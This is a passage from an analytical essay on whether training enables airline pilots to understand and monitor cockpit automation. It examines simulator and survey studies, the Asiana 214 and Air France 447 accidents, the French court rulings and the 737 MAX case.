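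| Event | Main reason | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turns sharply towards the localizer, the radio beam marking the runway's centreline, and flies through it | It approached the beam too fast, too close to the runway or at too steep an angle for the autopilot's standard turn | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| The pilot selects a new heading just after takeoff, but the aircraft flies straight on | The automation does not allow turns until the aircraft reaches a set height | 48.3% | 32.0% |
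| As a climbing aircraft prepares to level off, the pilot selects an altitude below it, but the climb continues | The automation is in altitude capture mode and does not respond to the new setting | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| The pilot correctly enters a change of runway, but the aircraft does not join the new approach | The change left a gap in the route, so the computer kept the last heading | 29.2% | 58.4% |
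| The pilot programs a descent correctly, but the aircraft misses its altitude limits | The aircraft's position, height and speed did not allow it to meet them | 21.3% | 60.7% |

The remaining pilots gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable explanations. (The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.)

The events were harder to explain the less their causes resembled ordinary flying. A pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the localizer after approaching it badly, so nearly everyone could explain that event. The next two depend on rules that exist only in the automation. The last two depend on how the flight computer stores a route and calculates a path, most of which the pilot can't see. Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. Hidden information probably contributed too, since the cockpit displays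 showed least about the cause in the most complex events.

A pilot with a low score might still have handled the event well. Someone who can't explain why the aircraft won't turn after takeoff can still disconnect the autopilot and turn by hand. Some of the events might not have applied to the aircraft the pilot was flying at the time, and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong. On the other hand, the questionnaire told pilots that something had gone wrong and gave them time to think about it, whereas in the air they would first have had to notice the problem.

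### Why experience made no difference to the answers

The pilots had flown between 205 and 20,500 hours, but Mauro and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the quality of a pilot's explanations and rank, years of flying, total hours or recent hours. Experience with automation and the source of a pilot's automation training didn't predict performance either.

Every pilot in the sample had been trained, so the study provides no estimate of R(0), the untrained failure rate, and we cannot use it to judge how much training achieves. Suppose untrained people could explain 5% of these events and any airline's course would raise this to 50%. A comparison of pilots from different airlines would then find no relationship between course and score, even though training had produced almost all of their understanding.

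The measure of training was also crude. Pilots reported how much they had learned about automation from sources such as airline courses, other pilots and their own experience, but not how many hours they had spent learning or what the lessons covered. Two pilots who said they had learned the same amount from their airline's initial course could have learned quite different things.

The more experienced pilots had also generally trained earlier, so the effects of experience and training are hard to separate. Captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418, but first officers said they had learned significantly more about automation from their initial airline training. Mauro and colleagues suggest that early training may have changed as automation spread to training aircraft. If newer courses teach automation better, the first officers' training could have cancelled out the captains'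 advantage in experience, but the study can't test this.

Mauro and colleagues conclude more narrowly that current training does not ensure that pilots consistently develop a deep understanding of their automation, and their results support this well. The results also fit Sarter and Woods's suspicion about overconfidence. Only eight pilots said they knew a small or very small amount about automation, yet more than half of the pilots given the hardest event couldn't offer a single acceptable explanation.

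### How often automation surprises pilots in service

Pilots' own reports give a better idea of how often these problems arise in everyday flying. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so this is about one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and de Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has one serious enough to report every one to three years.

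*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) further analyzes the same survey, using the most recent surprise each pilot could remember. Only one of these surprises damaged the aircraft. The pilot who answered the survey noticed the problem in 89% of cases, the other pilot pointed it out in 5%, and an alert did so in 7%.

We can't use these figures to estimate how often pilots fail to correct a misunderstanding. The survey includes surprises that pilots noticed and fixed, which aren't failures, and it misses misunderstandings that nobody discovered. Three a year is therefore probably too low as a count of all misunderstandings and much too high as a count of uncorrected ones.

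It is also unclear how many of the surprises came from gaps in knowledge. Pilots, who could choose more than one cause, reported a system malfunction in 63% of cases, a wrong manual input in 24% and a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%. *Models of Automation Surprise* treats the reported malfunctions as evidence that pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems are highly reliable. This is probably right for many of them, since pilots who don't know about a mode change may well think something has broken. But nobody checked the individual cases, and some may have been real malfunctions.

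De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The finding on experience seems to conflict with Mauro and colleagues' results, but pilots can learn to expect what the automation will do without knowing why. A captain who has seen a runway change go wrong several times will watch the next one closely, but may still be unable to explain what went wrong. Experienced pilots may also avoid the modes that used to surprise them.

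A Boeing survey from 2011 shows how much of this learning takes place after the type rating. The FAA and industry working group on cockpit automation summarised it in a 2013 report. In their first six months on their current aircraft, 61% of pilots had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system, and only 25% said they had been adequately prepared. It took 62% of them between three and twelve months of airline flying to feel comfortable with the system. (FlightGlobal, reporting on a presentation of the study by Boeing's Barbara Holder, gives slightly different figures of 63% and three to six months.)

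All of these pilots had passed the official checks for their aircraft, but many were probably still learning the system long after their supervised flying ended. Pilots can also feel comfortable with the system without being competent, as the overconfident pilots in Sarter and Woods's study did.

### From 1996 to 2013

Regulators have known about the problem for at least 30 years. In April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. The crash led to the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a study of airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The study team heard concerns about pilots' awareness of which mode the automation was in for every aircraft it examined.

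Many of the causes the team identified were in the cockpit design. Mode changes were easy to miss on a display that also showed the more eye-catching speed and altitude. Manufacturers also gave similar modes different names. Open descent on the Airbus A320, for example, worked in basically the same way as flight level change on a Boeing. On some aircraft, a button lit up when the pilot selected a mode, even if the mode had not engaged. There were also too many modes. None of the airlines that commented on this used all of them, but each mode was wanted by at least one airline.

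The 2013 working group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports from pilots, along with data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. Accident investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents, or about seven of the 26. The group had picked these accidents because they involved the systems it was studying, so the percentage does not apply to airline accidents in general. Mode selection errors also don't always reflect a misunderstanding, because a pilot who knows the modes well can still press the wrong button.

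By then manufacturers had changed some new cockpits to encourage pilots to read the mode display instead of the selection panel. Airlines had emphasized mode awareness more in training, and some required pilots to call out every mode change. The working group judged these measures "only partially successful" and found that problems with selecting, noticing and understanding modes were still common.

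The observers' notes help explain why. The group analysed more than 2,200 of them, from flights on which an observer had rated the crew's use of automation as either poor or outstanding. How pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings during climb and descent. Crews could announce and cross-check each mode as the procedures required and still be confused about what the aircraft would do. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what each mode would do and had briefed each other in more detail than the rules required. Several airlines told the group that they had focused so much on mode awareness that they had neglected the flight path.

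This agrees with the eye-tracking results. A callout shows that a pilot has read the display, but nine of the Boeing 747 pilots looked at VNAV ALT without acting on it.

### Whether the problem has shrunk

Nobody seems to have given the same test to comparable groups of pilots in different decades, so there is no direct way to measure the trend. Sixteen of 20 pilots failed the takeoff question in 1993, and 16 of 20 failed to correct the wrong mode in 2007, but this is a coincidence, since the aircraft and the tasks were different.

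Mitchell, Vermeulen and Naidoo (2009) compared similar surveys of pilots' opinions on computerised cockpits from 1991, 2001 and 2008. They found that some of the pilots' perceptions had changed, but a number of factors had stayed the same. Because these surveys measured attitudes, they can't show whether pilots had become better at predicting what their aircraft would do.

More recently, AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet, discussed a newsletter from NASA's reporting system for pilots and found that the most common crew errors were the same as in the past. According to AIN, pilots' growing reliance on satellite navigation and computer-flown routes has made these errors worse. The newsletter's first example, a case of poor mode awareness, involved a corporate jet, so the newsletter doesn't cover only airline crews. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how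 often an error occurs.

Barshi (2024) writes in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that airlines put tremendous effort into teaching pilots the automation's states and the transitions between them, but that people still struggle to supervise it, and above all to take over in time. This is the judgement of one expert, a NASA researcher with type ratings on Airbus and Boeing airliners, but it fits the studies.

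The harm from accidents overall has clearly fallen. The working group called commercial aviation the safest it had ever been, and noted that a safety programme launched in 1998 had reported an 83% reduction in the US fatality rate by 2007. It credited many things, including more reliable engines, collision and terrain warnings, better procedures and better pilot training, so we can't infer from the decline that pilots misunderstand their automation less often. They may misunderstand it about as often as before but be better protected when they do.

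The failures continue, which is enough for Premise 2, but none of this evidence gives the value of P(h). The simulator studies overstate it for everyday flying because the researchers chose difficult situations, and the surveys can't supply it because nobody knows how many situations needed correcting.

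## Two accidents and what their crews had been taught

Accident reports are more useful for Premise 3 than for P(h), whose value they can't supply either. Investigators compare a crew's training records with what went wrong. If the pilots failed at something they had learned and practised, the accident is a failure despite training. If nobody had taught it to them, the accident shows only that their course had a gap.

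A strict version of this test requires the crew to have practised the skill as well as been taught it, in conditions reasonably like those of the flight. Parts of the Asiana 214 accident pass, mainly the crew's failure to watch the airspeed. Very little of the Air France 447 accident does, because the two copilots had never practised at high altitude what they suddenly had to do there.

### The pilots of Asiana 214

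On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) contains the main findings. The aviation writer James Albright reproduces long extracts from the full report, including investigators' interviews with Asiana's pilots.

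The pilot flying was a 45-year-old trainee captain. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), he had 9,684 flying hours and had been a captain on the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, but he had flown a real 777 for only 33.5 hours. He had finished ground school and the simulator course by the end of May, and had completed eight of the 20 supervised airline flights that Korean rules required. Of three instructors who had flown with him, one rated him above average and another found nothing remarkable. The third complained of poor briefings, poor monitoring and departures from procedure, but wasn't too worried because the trainee had more supervised flights to come.

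The pilot monitoring was his instructor, who had 12,307 flying hours, 3,208 of them on the 777. The instructor had qualified for that role less than four weeks earlier, and this was his first flight in it. His instructor training had not included supervising a trainee on an airline flight while an experienced instructor watched. A first officer who had flown the 777 since 2012 sat behind them as an observer during the landing.

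The man at the controls had therefore not finished his training on the 777. The other two pilots had finished theirs and didn't catch his mistake, so only they are examples of failure after a complete course.

### How the autothrottle went into HOLD

The glideslope at San Francisco was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent without it. They could use the view of the runway, the navigation display and a row of four lights beside the runway, which show more white when an aircraft is too high and more red when it is too low.

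About 14 nautical miles from the airport, a controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until five miles out. The aircraft was in flight level change, which works much like the 737's level change mode. When the trainee set a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down. The descent rate fell to about 300 feet per minute, and the aircraft drifted above the proper path. The trainee switched to vertical speed mode but mostly chose a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow to get back down to the path.

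At the five-mile point, the aircraft was at 2,085 feet and 174 knots, about 400 feet too high. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later started from the same position in a simulator and could not settle the aircraft for landing by the time it reached 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. They did so consistently when they started at the same speed on the correct path. The crew's difficulties with the automation began after they had already failed to manage the aircraft's height, a more ordinary error.

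The automation then stopped controlling the speed in five steps:

1. The trainee set 3,000 feet on the panel, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already well below it.
2. At 11:26:26, at about 1,550 feet and 172 knots, he selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. This mode flies towards the selected altitude, which was now above the aircraft. The autothrottle therefore started to add thrust for a climb, and the autopilot raised the nose.
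3. About three seconds later, he disconnected the autopilot. He pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.
4. When a pilot overrides the autothrottle in flight level change, it goes into HOLD. In HOLD it cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so the levers stay where the pilot puts them. This happened at 11:26:33, and the mode display showed HOLD with a green box around it for ten seconds.
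5. Five seconds later, he set 137 knots as the target speed. The number appeared on the panel as usual, but neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle was acting on it.

HOLD makes sense during an ordinary idle descent because the autopilot controls speed with the elevators, so the autothrottle isn't needed. The aircraft had been in HOLD a few minutes earlier, at 6,300 feet, with its speed under control. This time, HOLD left no automatic system controlling speed, because the autopilot was off and the trainee was moving the elevators himself.

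The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors, then turning the monitoring pilot's flight director back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off even briefly would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. But the instructor left his own on when he turned off the trainee's, so the autothrottle did not return to speed mode.

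### Seventy seconds without speed control

The flight recorder gives the following sequence.

| Time | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | Trainee sets 137 knots |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | Descending at 1,500 feet per minute, still too high |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | Speed on target, but the engines are near idle |
| 11:27:24 | 331 | 130 | Speed just below the 132-knot reference for landing, aircraft slightly low |
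| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | All four runway lights show red |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed caution sounds |
| 11:27:47 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed, with a stall warning |
| 11:27:50 | 0 | 106 | Aircraft hits the seawall |

At 500 feet the airspeed was passing through the correct value, so a quick glance at it would have been reassuring. But the engines were turning at 24% when they should have been at about 56%, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at this point. According to industry figures cited by the NTSB, crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to a landing.

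The observer called out "sink rate" three times as the descent steepened, because Asiana limited descent to 1,000 feet per minute below 1,000 feet, and the pilot flying slowed the descent in response. But none of the pilots spoke up about the airspeed as it fell below the target.

NTSB investigator William Bramble estimates that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24 (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). The instructor recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. He pushed the thrust levers forward about 11 seconds later, at 90 feet, according to the NTSB. The low-speed caution had sounded four seconds earlier, at about the last moment when more thrust could have saved the aircraft.

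Part of this delay came from each pilot thinking the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. The trainee remembered worrying that he would fail the training flight if all four lights turned red, so he raised the nose to avoid getting low, which slowed the plane further. All three pilots were tired, as it was about 3:30 in the morning in Seoul.

### What the crew and their instructors believed

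The trainee told investigators that the 777's autothrottle would always hold the selected speed as long as it was on. He thought it would take over again when he let go of the levers, and that it would apply full thrust if the aircraft reached its minimum speed. He compared this to a protection on the Airbus A320, which he had flown before. The 777 did have a feature that engaged the autothrottle at low speed, but it didn't work in HOLD. The trainee admitted that he was not confident he understood the system and thought he needed to study more.

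Some of the people training Asiana's pilots had the same gap in their knowledge. Investigators asked four instructors who had flown with one of the two pilots what would happen if a pilot pulled the levers back in this situation. Two correctly answered that the autothrottle would go into HOLD. One didn't know, and one thought it would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again. A contractor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the 777 simulator since 2006 learned that HOLD removed the low-speed protection only when Boeing updated the manual in 2012.

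It is not entirely clear whether anyone had taught the trainee about this. Asiana's chief 777 pilot knew about the missing protection but told investigators it wasn't in the airline's training curriculum. He thought pilots knew of it from Boeing's operating manual. But a ground instructor recalled warning a class that included the trainee. The instructor had three times seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed, and according to FlightGlobal he still didn't understand why. He called it an anomaly, though Boeing had designed the system to work that way.

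A warning of this kind hardly counts as training. The instructor could tell his students that the autothrottle sometimes failed to hold speed, but not when this would happen or what to do about it. A student could easily have taken the problem for a rare fault. On the strict test, the trainee's mistaken belief about HOLD was mainly due to a gap in his course.

Pilots outside Asiana had the same problem. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, described an FAA test pilot who was alarmed in 2010 when the autothrottle on the Boeing 787 he was flying didn't maintain speed in HOLD. The test pilot had 500 hours on the 777, whose autothrottle has essentially the same logic. The head of 777 training at another large airline told Sumwalt that pilots had not understood the feature well at all before the accident.

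Boeing responded to the 2010 flight by adding clearer guidance to the 787 manuals. Sumwalt wrote that Boeing did nothing for the 777, although the simulator instructor's account suggests that it revised the 777 manual in 2012. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, Sumwalt thought that a reader could work out the behaviour only by piecing the documents together, because nothing in them made it clear.

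These cases show that highly qualified pilots can misunderstand an important mode, as Premise 2 claims. But if the manuals and courses didn't explain the mode properly, the cases are poor evidence for Premise 3.

### Boeing's account and Asiana's

Before the NTSB published its findings, the manufacturer and the airline each gave it an explanation of the accident. In its submission, quoted by GeekWire, Boeing said that all the aircraft's systems had worked as expected and had not contributed to the accident. Boeing said the crew had failed to monitor and control their speed, thrust and path, and could have avoided the accident by abandoning the landing in time.

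Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault for losing speed but also blamed the aircraft. It argued that inconsistent logic had disabled the minimum-speed protection and, as AIN (2014) reported, that the warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed was "inadequate". The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that Asiana also claimed the design misled pilots into believing the system was still holding their speed.

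The NTSB's finding on probable cause was close to Boeing's account. The board said that the crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, and the crew monitored airspeed inadequately and decided late to abandon the landing. But the first contributing factor it listed supported much of Asiana's case. The board found that the autothrottle and autopilot were complex and that both Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

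The other contributing factors were:

- poor communication between the pilots about their use of the automation;
- the trainee's inadequate training in visual approaches;
- inadequate supervision by the instructor;
- fatigue.

Asiana told the press that it agreed with these conclusions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says*.

The NTSB also found fault with Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible. The trainee had used a glideslope on all his approaches during supervised flying, and this was his first visual approach without one outside the simulator. The investigators thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. He had also not adjusted the trim, which reduces the force a pilot needs to hold the nose up. He was already pulling with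 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, so the extra pull needed as the aircraft slowed was less obvious. Bramble suggested that the trainee had picked up this habit on the A320, which trims itself.

Boeing and Asiana were each right about part of the accident. A pilot can read an airspeed indicator without knowing about HOLD, and all three pilots had years of training in doing so. But people look less often at something they believe a machine is controlling, so the gap in the trainee's knowledge probably made him worse at monitoring too. According to Bramble, the crew were slow to notice the problem mainly because they believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. He adds that over-reliance on automation is hard to remove through practice and training, which directly supports Premise 3, though only in general terms.

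### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

All three pilots had a type rating for the aircraft. The captain had 10,988 flying hours, including 1,747 on the type. He had gone to rest shortly before the emergency, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot who was flying had 2,936 hours, including 807 on the type, and the other had 6,547, including 4,479 on the type.

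The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed with one another. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, and the autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle, disconnected soon after.

The flight control computers also switched from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Normal law prevents this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law removes that protection, and on this flight it also made the aircraft's roll more sensitive to the sidestick.

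The copilot took control and corrected a roll to the right, but he also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute to almost 38,000 feet, losing speed. At 02:10:51 the stall warning started and sounded almost continuously for 54 seconds. A pilot must lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised. The stall warning soon stopped because the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots, and the computers treat angle of attack readings as invalid below that speed. When the copilot later lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea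 at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The probes had recovered long before this. According to the BEA, the initial speed errors lasted about a minute at most. If the pilots had kept roughly the same pitch and thrust, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to its cruising altitude until the readings returned.

### What the copilots had practised

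Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. If the problem endangered the flight, the pilots were to switch off the autopilot, flight directors and autothrust, and set a memorized pitch and thrust. The settings were 5 degrees nose-up with climb thrust above 10,000 feet, and 15 degrees nose-up with full thrust just after takeoff. Once the aircraft was safe, the pilots could level off and look up more exact settings in a table.

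Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA found that they had practised it only at low altitude and had no high-altitude training in flying the aircraft by hand. A pilot who remembered the takeoff pitch settings and used them at 35,000 feet would raise the nose far too much, though nobody knows whether this influenced the copilot flying that night.

Similarly, the copilots had learned to respond to a stall warning in basic exercises at lower altitude, but the BEA thought their limited exposure to stalls, stall warnings and the shaking that accompanies a stall might explain why they didn't recognise the sound. Pilots can also mistake the shaking for a sign of flying too fast. More than a minute after the warning first sounded continuously, the copilot who was flying said he thought they were going extremely fast, and moved to extend the speedbrakes.

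The investigators also listed startle among the contributing factors. The autopilot disconnected at night, near storms, and the copilots never settled how to divide the work between them. A more familiar procedure might have given them something to do in the first few seconds, but the BEA could not determine how far practice would have reduced their confusion.

### Why this was only partly mode confusion

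On Asiana 214, the pilots thought the automation was still controlling the speed after it had stopped doing so. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected with an audible alarm. One copilot immediately announced that he had the controls, and the other read out the change to alternate law within about 20 seconds. Both knew that some of the automation had stopped working, but they did not understand the condition of the aircraft.

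Mode confusion may still have played a part. The copilot may have known that the aircraft was in alternate law but continued to fly it as if it could not stall, which would count as mode confusion on the broad definition. The BEA listed the difficulty of grasping the implications of alternate law as a possible reason why the crew didn't respond to the stall warning. But this is an inference from the copilot's actions and a few words on the voice recorder, whereas the Asiana trainee survived and could explain what he had believed.

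The flight director may also have misled him. Its bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back several times in changing modes, and at times they indicated that he should raise the nose. The BEA thought the bars might have led the crew to believe their actions were correct. If he followed them, that was a form of automation bias. The procedure that the crew didn't carry out required them to switch the flight directors off, which would have removed this source of error.

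### The French courts on training

Training was central to the criminal case, which outlasted the technical investigation of the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but appeal judges sent both companies to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. It found some acts of imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

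On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court reversed the acquittals and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It fined each €225,000, the maximum.

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of the faults behind the convictions, finds that Air France's training was partly absent and partly unsuitable for the situation the crew faced. Several Air France crews had encountered the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009, but the airline handled their safety reports badly and didn't pass on what other pilots needed to know.

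The court found four faults by Airbus, three of which also concerned training or procedures:

- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court held that this would have enabled the crew to respond correctly, and experts had testified that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- It had rated the failure of the speed probes as "major" when it should have been "hazardous". The lower rating kept the EU's aviation regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training.
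- It had been slow to inform airlines, which delayed their decisions about extra training.
- It had not designed the cockpit to display a general message explaining the source of the failure in the first few seconds.

The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the accident. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The list of faults is more measured, describing each as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths.

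The convictions may be overturned. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, and pointed out that prosecutors had sought an acquittal at the first trial. Air France also said it would appeal.

A criminal court decides whether a company was negligent and whether its negligence contributed to the deaths, so its verdict can't settle how pilots with better training would have performed. The trial court and the appeal court both found shortcomings but disagreed about whether they caused the crash. For Premise 3, the conviction matters less than the finding that the training was missing, which the appeal court and the BEA agree on.

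### Which failures happened despite training

The table sorts the main failures by kind. Several belong to more than one kind, because poor design often makes a gap in knowledge or practice more dangerous.

| Failure | Kind | Had the pilots learned and practised the right response? |
|---|---|---|
| Asiana: selecting a mode that would climb to 3,000 feet | Missed monitoring | Probably learned; the trainee seems to have forgotten the altitude he had just set |
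| Asiana: believing the autothrottle would still hold the speed | Missing knowledge, poor design | No, apart from one poorly explained warning |
| Asiana: not noticing HOLD or the falling speed | Missed monitoring | Yes for airspeed; doubtful for the meaning of HOLD |
| Asiana: staying too high and not trimming | Unpractised skill | Only partly |
| Asiana: abandoning the landing too late | Missed monitoring, then startle | They knew the rule, but had unclear roles |
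| Air France: pulling the nose up after the autopilot disconnected | Startle, unpractised skill | Not at high altitude |
| Air France: not using the unreliable-airspeed procedure | Unpractised skill, poor design | Only at low altitude |
| Air France: not recognising the stall | Unpractised skill, poor design | Only in limited, low-altitude exercises |
| Air France: not acting on the loss of stall protection | Possibly missing knowledge or startle | Unclear |

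The Asiana crew's failure to notice their falling airspeed is the best support for Premise 3. Pilots learn from their first lessons to monitor airspeed during an approach, and they practise it on every flight. The instructor had completed his training on the 777 and flown it for more than 3,000 hours. His instructor course had a gap, but he did not need teaching experience to see that the aircraft was 10 knots too slow.

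The case is weaker because he did not understand HOLD. If he had known that nothing was controlling the speed, he might have checked it sooner, so a gap in training may explain some of the monitoring failure. But airline training requires pilots to monitor the speed whatever the autothrottle is doing, partly because the autothrottle might fail. To be a useful safeguard, monitoring has to work even when pilots don't already know about the problem.

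The trainee's belief about HOLD is the clearest case of mode confusion in either accident, but it gives Premise 3 little support. Asiana's curriculum left out the relevant fact, it was hard to find in Boeing's manuals, and some instructors didn't know it. Anyone citing the belief as proof that training doesn't work would first have to show that the trainee had received that training.

Air France 447 fits Premise 3 even less well. The copilots lacked high-altitude practice in the two skills they most needed, flying by hand and dealing with unreliable airspeed. Their failure to respond to the stall warning is harder to judge. They had learned what the warning meant, and it sounded for almost a minute, but they had practised stalls very little, and the warning stopped and started in a misleading way.

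Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the whole accident, however. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings. Those crews seldom carried out the memorised steps of the procedure either, which suggests they weren't much better prepared. Yet they mostly stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude, and all landed safely. The copilots of Air France 447 shared a weakness in training with many other crews, but it became fatal only in combination with the sharp climb, the startle and the confusing warnings.

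## Whether better training would have prevented the failures

The crews of Asiana 214 and Air France 447 had thousands of flying hours, but their training had left out some of the knowledge and practice they needed. A critic of Premise 3 can generalise that airlines teach pilots to select modes, follow procedures and pass checks, but spend little time on automation that behaves unexpectedly. On this view, if pilots then fail when the automation surprises them, their failures show that the syllabus is poor, but not how well people could learn to supervise a machine.

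The critic is right that better training would have prevented many of the failures. Pilots have often coped much better with surprises when researchers changed what they practised. The objection is weaker for failures of attention. People check reliable automation less even when they know it can fail, and the courses researchers have tried reduce this habit but don't eliminate it.

### What airline courses left out

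Trainers supply much of the evidence for the objection. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on interviews with airlines, training centres and instructors, as well as the accident data cited earlier. Trainers consistently told the working group that courses concentrated on "pristine" flights, in which the aircraft stays on its planned path. Pilots got little practice at recovering from deviations, although these happen often in service and can quickly become dangerous if pilots handle them badly.

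Courses also taught pilots which buttons to press more than how the systems worked. Pilots learned the automation by watching it run in a simulator without motion, and trainers thought this gave them a habit of reacting to events that persisted when they later flew by hand. Courses rarely covered subtle or partial failures. Many airlines did not show their instructors how to teach automation, and manufacturers did not always explain its logic. Some training centres had written their own manuals and not updated them, so pilots learned procedures that differed from those for the aircraft they later flew.

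Lack of time explains some of these gaps. Compulsory manoeuvres already filled the courses, so an airline that wanted to add a topic usually had to cut another. Many programmes and trainees also concentrated on passing the next check. The group found that, as a result, pilots often train themselves on ordinary flights, where no instructor can set up a useful problem.

Accident investigators identified gaps in knowledge in more than 40% of the accidents the group reviewed and 30% of the major incidents. These included an incomplete understanding of how the modes of the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system affect one another. We can't infer that better courses would have prevented 40% of the accidents, because a pilot may have forgotten something the course taught, or might have remembered it and crashed for another reason. But the percentages are high enough to make the objection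 plausible.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the omission was deliberate. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single angle of attack sensor. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

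Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could convert to the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. Boeing assumed they would treat any MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the tail's electric motor keeps running. All 737 pilots had learned to switch that motor off. Indonesian investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash.

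Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually switched off the motor and completed their flight. But relying on crews to work out the procedure in time, perhaps without extra help, is a poor substitute for telling every crew what the aircraft may do.

The second aircraft crashed in March 2019, even though Boeing and the FAA had already sent airlines a description of the symptoms and a reminder of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moves the tail, but they were flying too fast to move it by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had read about the problem but had never practised handling it in a simulator.

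The Lion Air crash is therefore one of the clearest cases against Premise 3. The manufacturer had withheld the relevant fact, so nobody can say the failure happened despite training. The crash also shows how closely training and design can depend on each other. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and required pilots to train in a simulator. Because regulators made both changes together, we can't determine from the aircraft's later record how much the training contributed.

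### Emergencies that happen on schedule

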